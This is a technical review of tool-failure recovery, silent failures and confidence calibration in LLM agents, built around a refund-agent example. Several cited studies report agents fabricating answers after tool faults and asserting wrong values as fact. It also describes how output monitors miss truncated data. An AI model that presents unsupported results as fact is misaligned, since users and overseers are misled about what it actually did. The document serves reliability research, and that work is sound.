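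On these tasks, a limit of one new plan would lose most of the gain on ToolBench and more than half of it on NESTFUL, while a limit above three adds almost nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributes, because removing the verifier also stops new plans from being triggered, and so gives exactly the same results as allowing none. A fairer test would give the planner the same number of attempts but tell it only that the last one had failed.

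The best limit on repairs and new plans depends on how much the agent can know before it starts. A routine refund follows a fixed sequence, so it is reasonable to allow one repair and then escalate. If the customer has given no order number, the agent may have to search by name, then address, then delivery date, and each search depends on the result of the last. A sensible compromise is to allow many new plans while the agent only reads data, but at most one after it has tried to move money.

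### Reflection and training

Early work tried to improve recovery by having the model criticise itself. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads the note before trying again. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) then found that a model can make its answers worse by revising them without outside evidence. A refund agent that is unsure whether it paid gets no new information by reconsidering, but it can get some by calling `list_refunds`.

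Later results fit this distinction. Jin and colleagues use the same model as planner and verifier, but the verifier judges a tool's actual result, and the system improves with more rounds. ParaRecover adds that a correct reflection is not enough, because the model still has to turn it into a good plan.

Other teams train models on recovery directly. Tool-MVR (2025) trains on failed calls and their corrections, and Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, train on whole task records. They took records from ToolBench, inserted failures and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 examples. The training objective gives extra weight to the text that follows a marker for recovery:

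```
loss = loss on the whole record + λ × loss on the recovery steps
```

When a tool fails, PALADIN looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery action listed for it. With Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), the agent recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%, though the abstract also gives the higher figure as 89.86%.

Much of that gain comes from the lookup. Without it, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures, and the recovery rate of a trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 79.8% to 48.6%. One of the comparison agents, modelled on an earlier method, CRITIC, received the recovery instructions 70% of the time and recovered from 76.3% of failures with Gemma. GPT-5 produced the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a trained model may score well partly because it imitates the grader's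 style.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues separate training from instructions more cleanly. They put a "tool memory" into the prompt, with a list of equivalent tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often tasks recover from each error. They also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completed tasks. These are its success rates with injected faults on 402 retail tasks kept out of the training:

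| | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Trained model | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The memory helped more than twice as much as training. Part of its advantage may come from updating the estimates during the test with the benchmark's result for each finished task. Such feedback may be slower in real use, where a shop may not learn for days whether a refund was right. Even so, a list of which tools can replace which takes little work to write, so it is worth trying before training a model.

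### Faults the agent has not seen

Trained agents have to handle new tools and new faults, where the gains from training seem to shrink. The model that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained on retail tasks scored 2.7 points higher than the original on airline tasks with faults. It scored 1.5 points higher on 200 general function-calling tasks, a difference of three tasks. With a memory written for the new domain, the gains were 9.0 and 5.0 points. These tests changed the domain but kept the same kinds of fault.

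Vuddanti and colleagues tested their four models on errors missing from the stored list and report recovery rates of 79.8%, 89.7%, 94.7% and 96.1%. All four match the main test's figures to one decimal place, which is very unlikely for two different sets of errors. The text probably repeats the main results, so these figures can't count as evidence that the training carries over to new faults.

Faults can also interact. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) applied single kinds of fault to 15,456 test cases, then combined some of the faults. An agent's result on the harder of two faults was not enough to predict its result on both together. Each task had only one step, so the benchmark does not cover interactions that build up over a longer plan. The refund agent needs a test in which `issue_refund` times out and `list_refunds` lags at the same time, as well as a test of each fault alone.

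## Failures that look like success

A success flag shows that a call ran and returned a result. It doesn't show that the result is right. Suppose the customer first placed order 1042 for $50, then added a $30 item and paid $80 in all. `get_order` takes the total from a cached copy that predates the change, and the run goes like this:

1. `get_order` returns a total of $50 and reports success.
2. The agent requests a refund of $50. The payment service accepts it, because $50 is less than the $80 the customer paid.
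3. `list_refunds` returns one refund of $50, which matches the agent's request.
4. The agent tells the customer that they have a full refund.

All three calls succeeded, but the customer is $30 short. The payment service rejected $100 in the earlier example, but it would not reject an amount that is too low. The read-back in step 3 doesn't catch the error either, because the agent took the expected amount from the same stale record.

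Each component here worked as designed. The cache returned what it had stored, and the payment service paid what the agent asked for. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, therefore treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain, from the agent through the wrapper and the interface to the tool.

Some wrong values are harmless. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, count an error as critical only if the distance between the tool's output *o* and the correct output *o\** exceeds what the task can tolerate:

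```
d(o, o*) > ε
```

For the street name on a refunded order, ε is large, since a misspelling changes nothing. For the amount it is zero.

### Silent failures in a working system

Most evidence on silent failures comes from faults that researchers inject, so it says little about how they arise in practice. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, collected 22 of them over eight weeks from a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each case, something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

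| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A messaging app folds messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in three places, all wrong, and runs unfiltered for five days |
| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A used-up quota reaches the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turns error messages into a news analysis |
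| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Nobody schedules a finished job, so it never runs |

Wu calls fabrication failures "fail-plausible". In Wu's example, a malformed character in scraped text made a request fail with an HTTP 400 error. A logging function wrote the error text to the channel that the next program read as data, so a cache filled with error messages. A model asked to find common themes in the cache then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A one-operator change fixed this by sending the log text to a separate error channel.

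The failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that looked normal. `list_refunds` would mislead the refund agent in the same way if it lacked permission to read the refunds and returned an empty list.

A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. The comparison is partly circular because the collection excludes failures that tests caught early. But 67 of the checks also failed silently, running an empty piece of code and passing every time for months.

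These proportions come from one system with one attentive operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude had also helped build the system and drafted the paper. The incidents are good evidence of how silent failures happen, but they only weakly support estimates of how common each kind is.

### How often agents notice a wrong value

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan measured separately whether an agent detects a fault and what it does next. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks with several user turns, such as booking travel or managing files. In the corrupted tool results, a number was off by 20 to 60 percent, an item was missing from a list, or a field was replaced. A judge model that wasn't told which trials had faults read what the agent wrote after the call and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its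 classifications matched a human reader's in 86 percent of a sample.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% is probably unrelated to the corruption. The three explicit errors need very different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often:

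| Condition | Noticed | Same end state as a clean run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | +1.85 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | +0.56 |

Agents changed the arguments in most of the repeated calls. They made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials with a fault.

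Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run of the same model on the same task. Two clean runs end in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices vary. Compared with that baseline, only the missing-tool fault clearly reduced recovery. Without the baseline, three of the four faults would have seemed to make about 40% of the tasks fail.

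This measure compares only the state of the environment, which makes a corrupted value look almost harmless. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user, the environment is unchanged and the trial counts as recovered. The refund agent would do lasting damage because it writes the wrong amount into a payment.

Agents that noticed a fault recovered about as often as agents that didn't (55.6% versus 55.7% of trials). When comparing trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed recovered modestly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after also accounting for the model.

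Newer and stronger models have the same weakness. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks such as recommending products. Every model started from the same half-finished tasks, in which the value at one chosen point was correct, plausible but wrong, or missing with an explicit failure. This allows a cleaner comparison than injecting faults into free runs, where each agent has a different history when it meets the fault. Across 167 such points, the models completed 72% to 83% of tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the explicit failure and 28% to 40% with the wrong value.

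The models noticed only 21% to 34% of the wrong values. These rates aren't directly comparable with Kraishan's 58.8%, because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it also took remedial action. Models noticed 34% of numbers in the wrong range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow, which can look sensible until someone compares them with the rest of the task.

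In this benchmark, an agent could always get the right value by calling the original tool again. When the agent noticed the error, it succeeded in 65.5% of runs if it made that call and 38.7% if it didn't. Even with that call, about a third of these runs failed. In one, the agent recovered two correct topics but merged them, although the task was to choose one.

Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of the benchmark because an agent needs earlier or timestamped evidence to recognise them. The refund agent has the same difficulty recognising that the $50 total is stale, because nothing in its conversation contradicts it. `get_order` could supply some of the missing evidence by reporting when it last updated its copy of the order.

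### From bad data to a false answer

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford examined what agents tell the user after a fault. Their agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, under nine types of fault. Each of the 2,100 runs with a fault assigned ended in a correct answer, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent asserted as fact. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%.

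The type of fault made a bigger difference than the model. These are the outcomes for five of the nine types, in percent:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the result had only one row. But "fabricated" here also covers answers in which the agent invented nothing. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported the partial sum of $32,000 as total revenue, instead of $48,750.

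When faults persisted, agents that retried less fabricated more often. Those that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. Kaynar and colleagues call the main mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. In 91% of runs with truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call no more than once.

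The retry figures alone can't establish the cause, since an agent has little reason to retry a call that seems to have worked. A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, in about 20% with a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% with an explicit denial. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

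### Whether reasoning or a warning helps

The two studies seem to conflict on reasoning. Kraishan paired three reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer, with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. When Kaynar and colleagues removed their agents' written reasoning, leaving only actions, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with truncated data.

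Both results can be right, because the studies compare different things. Kraishan's non-reasoning models could still comment on a result between calls, so that study compares some reasoning with more, while the other compares some with none. Kraishan also counts an agent as missing a fault if it noticed the fault but didn't mention it, and the 9.3 points cover loud faults as well as silent ones. In a third comparison, from *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 tasks with silent faults, both without extended reasoning and with up to 8,192 tokens of it. An agent probably needs some room to comment on what a tool returned, and longer deliberation seems to add little. Settling the question would require varying the amount of reasoning from none to a great deal on the same tasks.

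The evidence on warnings is also mixed. In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave models simple arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator that changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign. Models often copied the wrong number, even for problems they could solve alone. When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+. When models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers.

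In Kraishan's study, telling agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected had no such effect. They noticed 60.6% of corrupted values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The test included only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not hold for other models. Kraishan suggests that the instruction works less well in the middle of a task, when the agent also has a plan to carry out, whereas the models in the calculator test judged one output at a time. Those models could also check an answer by redoing the multiplication, but an agent can't work out for itself what a customer paid.

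Two further tests support the second explanation. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and not to state any value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when a tool denied permission, but it went from 38% to 40% when data were truncated, because an agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues made three models consider whether to verify each result before using it. The models noticed more errors and called the original tool more often, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before. A prompt can make an agent check a result more carefully, but the agent still needs something to compare the result with and has to act on what it finds.

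### Checking the final answer

A monitor outside the agent can do part of this comparison in code. The one that Kaynar and colleagues built uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to watch each run after the first error and give advice up to five times. It then applies four checks to the final answer:

1. Grounding: code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
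2. Restatement: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again, and code checks the new version.
3. Recalculation: if the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. This check comes before any rejection for lack of grounding, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: the monitor's model judges whether the remaining answers address the question that the user asked.

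A rejection is not final, since the agent may revise its answer and submit it once more.

An early version asked the monitor's model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. The model was judging correctness without any way to verify it. In the final version, code does that check, and the model gets a question it can answer from the text.

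With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Part of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks. Not every agent gave more correct answers with the monitor. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The step-by-step supervision adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself.

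The monitor helps least with truncated data, the most dangerous fault. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift check it didn't fall at all. The monitor starts only after an error, and a truncated result contains none, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Its code checks also compare the answer with what the tools returned, so if a tool returns only half the rows, a total of those rows passes. The $50 refund would also pass, because the amount appears in the output of `get_order` and the answer addresses the customer's complaint.

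### Checking each result as it arrives

Panthi and Abdelfattah check the tool's results instead of the agent's answer. Their program studies clean runs and records which properties of each tool's results always hold. It keeps a rule only if every sample satisfies it and there are enough samples. The last column shows what could break five such rules in the refund shop:

| Rule | Minimum evidence | A result that breaks it |
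|---|---|---|
| A field repeats an argument of the call | 2 calls | The agent asks for order 1042 and gets order 1024 |
| A number is positive | 3 samples | The total is −$80 |
| A field takes one of at most eight values | 4 samples | The order's status is "404" |
| Two numbers fit a formula y = αx + β | 4 samples, 3 distinct values | The items cost $80 but the total is $50 |
| One date never precedes another | 2 samples | The delivery date is earlier than the order date |

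Other rules cover missing fields and wrong types. The program derived 15,041 rules from 400 clean workflows in under two seconds without calling a model.

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged and attaches a note. For an order with an impossible status, the agent could receive this:

```
{
  "tool_result": {"order": 1042, "total": 80.00, "status": "404"},
  "outcome_contract": {
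    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {"property": "unseen_category", "path": "status"},
    "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_order", "search_orders"]
  }
}
```

The note is advice that the agent may ignore. The test used 80 of the harder tasks from ToolMaze, all with silent faults, and four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Completion rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). A separate test with MiniMax M3 gave a similar gain, from 5 to 20 of 80. The system prompt in both conditions already included an instruction to consider whether a tool's output was coherent, so the low starting rate is more evidence that a general instruction does little.

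The note seems to work mainly because it lists recovery tools. In a control experiment, two DeepSeek models completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 when every tool result came with a warning, and 43 when the warning included the list. Most of the gain came from one of the two models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result fits the earlier finding that a list of equivalent tools in the prompt helped an agent more than training did. However, ToolMaze's harder tasks are built around alternative tools, and in the refund shop a list is useful only if another tool can supply the right amount.

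A second test, on 50 retail tasks, more closely resembled the refund shop. The researchers corrupted the result of the call that reads an order's details. When the result showed an impossible order status, the note raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's completions from 6 to 20. When it showed a payment that didn't match the item total, the model completed 35 tasks both with and without the note. Most of those tasks succeeded despite the wrong number, so the note had little room to help.

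False alarms do harm even though the note blocks nothing. On 114 runs without faults, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it. But five tasks that had succeeded without the monitor failed with it, and five that had failed without it succeeded.

The monitor's biggest limitation is that it detects only violations of its rules. In an audit, it flagged about 80% of ToolMaze's own silent faults. The researchers then tested eight faults based on Wu's incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. The detection rate fell to 46% with one DeepSeek model and 45% with the other. In the first model's runs, the monitor caught 83% of wrong structured values but only 22% of errors hidden in plausible text. With each model, it missed all eight truncated results. The same number of tasks, about two thirds, succeeded with and without the monitor's notes.

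The $50 refund would get past this monitor too. Its rules check the fields of a result against each other and against the arguments of the call, and the stale record is consistent because it lists $50 worth of items and a total of $50. Catching the error requires comparing the record with a second source, such as the payment service, which has a record of the $80. The shop's developer could have the harness fetch that figure before the refund and show the agent both amounts if they differ.

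## Whether the confidence that tools report is calibrated

A confidence score on the stale $50 record would have helped the refund agent only if it had been lower than the score on a correct record. Many scores can't differ in this way because they describe the tool or the search query rather than the individual result. At least five different numbers are called "confidence". In the table, a sub-agent is a second language model that the agent calls as a tool.

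| Number | Example in the refund shop | Is it the probability that this result is right? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's output | A model reads a complaint and gives "arrived broken" 0.9 | It is meant to be, but only a test can show whether it is accurate |
| A similarity score | A search for "blue lamp, Smith" finds order 1042 with a score of 0.9 | No, it measures how alike two texts are |
| A constant | The developer writes 0.9 into the code of `get_order` | No, it is an opinion about the tool |
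| A success rate from logs | 90 of the last 100 calls to `get_order` succeeded | No, it estimates the probability for an average call |
| A stated figure | A sub-agent writes that it is 90% sure | It is meant to be, but the model may have no good basis for it |

Similarity scores are the easiest to misread. Orders 1042 and 1024 may have almost identical descriptions, so a search for one can give the other a score of 0.97. Rescaling a score to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability.

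A language model's confidence score for the same answer can also vary with how the developer obtains it. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared four methods: asking the model to state a figure, measuring how often its repeated answers agree, averaging the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, and asking it whether the answer is true and reading off the probability of the word "True".

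### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if a fraction p of the results scored p are right. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Two further measures compare the scores with what happened:

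```
ECE   = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − mean score in bin b|
Brier = (1/n) × Σ (score − y)²      y = 1 if right, 0 if wrong
```

The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting results into bins by confidence score, usually ten bins of equal width. The ECE is the average absolute gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of results in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each result's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

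Suppose the shop's matching tool proposes an order for each of ten complaints:

| Score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The scores rank the matches very well but are very poorly calibrated. Of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong match, the right one scores higher in 24, so the AUC is 0.96. The six matches above 0.9 have a mean score of 0.95 and 83% of them are right, while the four below 0.9 have a mean score of 0.85 and none are right. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.41, and the Brier score is 0.38. The scores add up to 9.1, so an agent that treated them as probabilities would expect about nine right matches instead of five. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026) uses such a sum as a separate test of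 calibration.

A tool that gave all ten matches a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 and a better Brier score (0.25), but an AUC of only 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which matches to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out this limitation of calibration in general. An ECE is therefore of little use without an AUC. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate correct matches from incorrect ones, but it doesn't show which of the two is poor.

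The ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of bins. In small samples, chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys recent work on better ways to define and measure calibration error.

### The score in Pan and Hou's contract

Pan and Hou proposed the Normalized Tool Contract in May 2026 and use it in a commercial work-order management system with 85 tools. Each tool response has eight fields: a success flag, a summary for the model, a version number, references to the records found, a flag for whether confirmation is required, a confidence score, evidence, and suggested next actions. A confidence score below 0.7 triggers automatic disambiguation, in which the agent has to choose among candidates.

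The developer of each tool sets an initial score, and the system combines it with the tool's recent record:

```
score = 0.3 × author's score + 0.7 × success rate over the last 100 calls
```

If the author wrote 0.9 and 60 of the last 100 calls succeeded, the score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.69, and the tool asks for disambiguation. With 62 successes, the score would be 0.70 and the tool would not ask, even if the request were ambiguous.

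The 0.69 is also too high as an estimate. If the tool keeps succeeding 60% of the time, its score will stay at about 0.69, because the author's opinion always has a weight of 30%. Pan and Hou describe the formula as based on Bayesian updating, but in a Bayesian estimate the weight of the initial opinion shrinks as calls accumulate. If the opinion counts as much as about 43 calls, a 30% weight is right only when the log holds 100 calls. The formula also changes a new tool's score too much. If the first two calls fail and the system calculates the success rate from those two alone, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.27. A Bayesian estimate that counted the opinion as 43 calls would fall only to 0.86.

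Pan and Hou don't define a successful call. If the log records every call that returns without an error as a success, `get_order` could return stale totals all week and keep a high score.

The paper gives two pieces of evidence for the score. People judged the results of 20 completed tasks, and comparing their judgements with the scores gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.087. Tools scored above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for tools scored below 0.6.

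Twenty tasks are far too few to measure an ECE of this size. A perfectly calibrated tool with five results at each of the scores 0.63, 0.73, 0.83 and 0.93 would have an average ECE of about 0.14 by chance alone. The reported 0.087 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with substantial errors in either direction.

Most of the gap between 91% and 48% could follow from the formula, because the score includes the success rate it is supposed to predict. If every author had written 0.9, a tool could score above 0.8 only with a success rate above 76%, and below 0.6 only with one below 47%. A fair test would fix each tool's score and then count successes over its next 100 calls, but Pan and Hou don't report doing this. The low group was probably small too. The 85 scores have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so if they are roughly normally distributed, only about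 six tools score below 0.6.

Even a perfect forecast of each tool's success rate would not help the refund agent detect the stale record, because with one score per tool, `get_order` reports the same confidence for the wrong $50 as for the right $80. Pan and Hou's sample responses suggest that their system also scores individual results, since one tool reports 0.95 for a preview and 0.99 after execution. They don't explain the 0.99, which is outside the range of 0.45 to 0.95 that they give for calibrated scores. In their limitations section, they say that the tool's author assigns the score, which fits neither the formula nor the samples.

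A test of the whole contract used 50 tasks and the model MiniMax-M2.7. The agent completed 44 tasks with the new interface and 32 with an ordinary one, and it used wrong or invented identifiers in 2 tasks instead of 14. But the new interface also included search by description, previews, and checks after each action, so the test doesn't show whether the confidence score contributed anything. The token figures conflict. In the main comparison, average use is 680 tokens higher with the new interface, while a later table lists a saving of 680 tokens per task.

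### Multiplying hand-set factors

Some tools build a score for each result from several parts. Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Schema Contracts*, describe a system that answers questions from tables, documents and other files. It gives each answer a confidence of

```
c = c_link × c_node × c_ground
```

The first factor is 1.0 if the system used a single tool and lower if it combined several. `c_node` is 1.0 if every condition in the question matched the data exactly and 0.8 if the weakest match was only part of a longer text. `c_ground` is 1.0 if the answer appears in structured data, 0.9 if a passage supports it, 0.7 if the support is partial, and 0 if nothing supports it. In the refund shop, a search for "Smith" that finds "Smithson", with partial support from an email, would get 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

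Multiplication is justified if the answer is right only when every step is right, and each factor is the probability that its step is right given that the earlier ones were:

```
P(A, B and C right) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)
```

If a tool finds the right customer 80% of the time, and the right order in 80% of those cases, it finds the right order for 64% of complaints. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates is valid only if their errors are independent. If two steps are each right 80% of the time, both are right in 80% of cases when their errors always coincide and in 60% when they never do. Multiplication is also wrong for combining separate pieces of evidence for the same claim. If a name and a delivery address both point to order 1042, the second match should raise the tool's reported confidence, but multiplying by another number below 1 lowers it.

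The factors chosen by Jonnalagedda and colleagues don't meet these requirements. Nobody measured whether partial text matches are right 80% of the time, and matching the conditions and finding support are partly two pieces of evidence for the same answer. In one error they report, the system was asked for the nickname of the 1932 gold medal winner and returned the name Rudolf Svensson from a table instead of "Starke Rudolf" from the linked biography. If the year matched exactly, their rules would give this wrong answer a confidence of 1.0, because it took a single lookup and came from structured data.

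The system's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks is not evidence that the score is calibrated either, because the published algorithm returns any answer with some support, whatever its score. The system has another hand-set score for pairs of columns that might link two tables. The paper states that this score only ranks candidates and is not a threshold for accepting them, which is a safer use of such a number.

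### Search tools

Tests on real tools show how far scores can be from the truth. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the relevance scores of seven models with human judgements from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. One model was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and TypeSafe promises that these probabilities are calibrated. The table gives results for Jev, the language model FLAN-UL2 and a small ranking model, MiniLM, on 2,786 pairs of a query and a passage. The researchers adjusted the "corrected" scores using judgements from an earlier year.

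| | Jev | FLAN-UL2 | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among those scored above 0.9 | 66% | 64% | 42% |
| ECE, raw | 0.211 | 0.248 | 0.503 |
| ECE, corrected | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Brier score, raw | 0.213 | 0.237 | 0.476 |
| Brier score, corrected | 0.147 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| AUC | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.766 |

All seven models were overconfident. Jev gave 1,006 of the pairs a score of exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those were wrong. Jev is much better than MiniLM at separating relevant from irrelevant passages, but their corrected ECEs are almost the same, so a developer who compared only the ECEs would miss the main difference between the two.

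Relevance is also a weaker property than correctness. A passage about refunds can be relevant to a complaint and still describe last year's rules. If an agent reads a relevance score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the passage is true, recalibrating the score for relevance cannot fix that error.

### Speech recognition

If customers complain by telephone, a speech tool has to turn "ten forty-two" into an order number. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured the confidence of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, on 400 sentences with added noise. They took the probability Whisper gave each token as its confidence. When the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04, and 5% of tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7. When the noise was 15 to 18 decibels louder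 than the speech, these figures were 0.24 and 22%.

Whisper's confidence scores separate right tokens from wrong ones rather poorly, even in light noise. A threshold that rejects about 25% of right tokens still accepts about 25% of wrong ones. Huo and colleagues tested only one medium-sized English version, and left out transcripts that were obviously invented. A separately trained confidence model may do better. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Whisper to score each word of a transcript, and it beat an established method on eight datasets from outside its training domain.

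### Medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared a decision model, Jev, with a language model, GPT-6 Sol, on a set of medical questions called MetaMedQA. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063, compared with 0.146 for the probabilities that GPT-6 Sol stated. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors than Jev, 237 compared with 346, but it stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 76% of them, compared with 14% for Jev. An agent that accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.9 would therefore accept 180 wrong answers from GPT-6 Sol and 48 from Jev.

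In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol did much better. Every answer it gave with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 was right. It stated that much confidence on almost all the examination questions, but on only about 23 of the 52 diagnostic cases (44%), so its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 12%. Jev's probabilities were close to the observed success rates on the examination questions but too high on the diagnostic cases. Both tests came from the same medical specialty.

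The same study points out that probabilities over a list of options don't allow for the right answer being missing from the list. A matching tool has this problem whenever a customer bought from another shop. If the probabilities of the five orders on its list must add up to 1, at least one order gets 0.2 or more, even though all five are wrong.

### Language models as tools

The calibration of general language models varies by model and question format. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) over 33 datasets of 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B and 0.184 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma's top answer had an average probability of 0.94 but was correct 73% of the time. Jev was slightly underconfident on single yes-or-no questions, but answered yes too readily when several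 labels could apply to the same text.

How often a score of 0.9 is right can also depend on which model produced it and, for the same model, on how the developer asked the question. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), 74% of the probabilities that GPT-6 Luna gave to the first token of its answer were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% for Jev and 16% for Qwen. Luna was less well calibrated than Jev on all eight reading tasks with human labels. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies, cites a task on which Jev was much better calibrated when it was asked about each option separately and the answers were rescaled than when it was asked to choose among the options.

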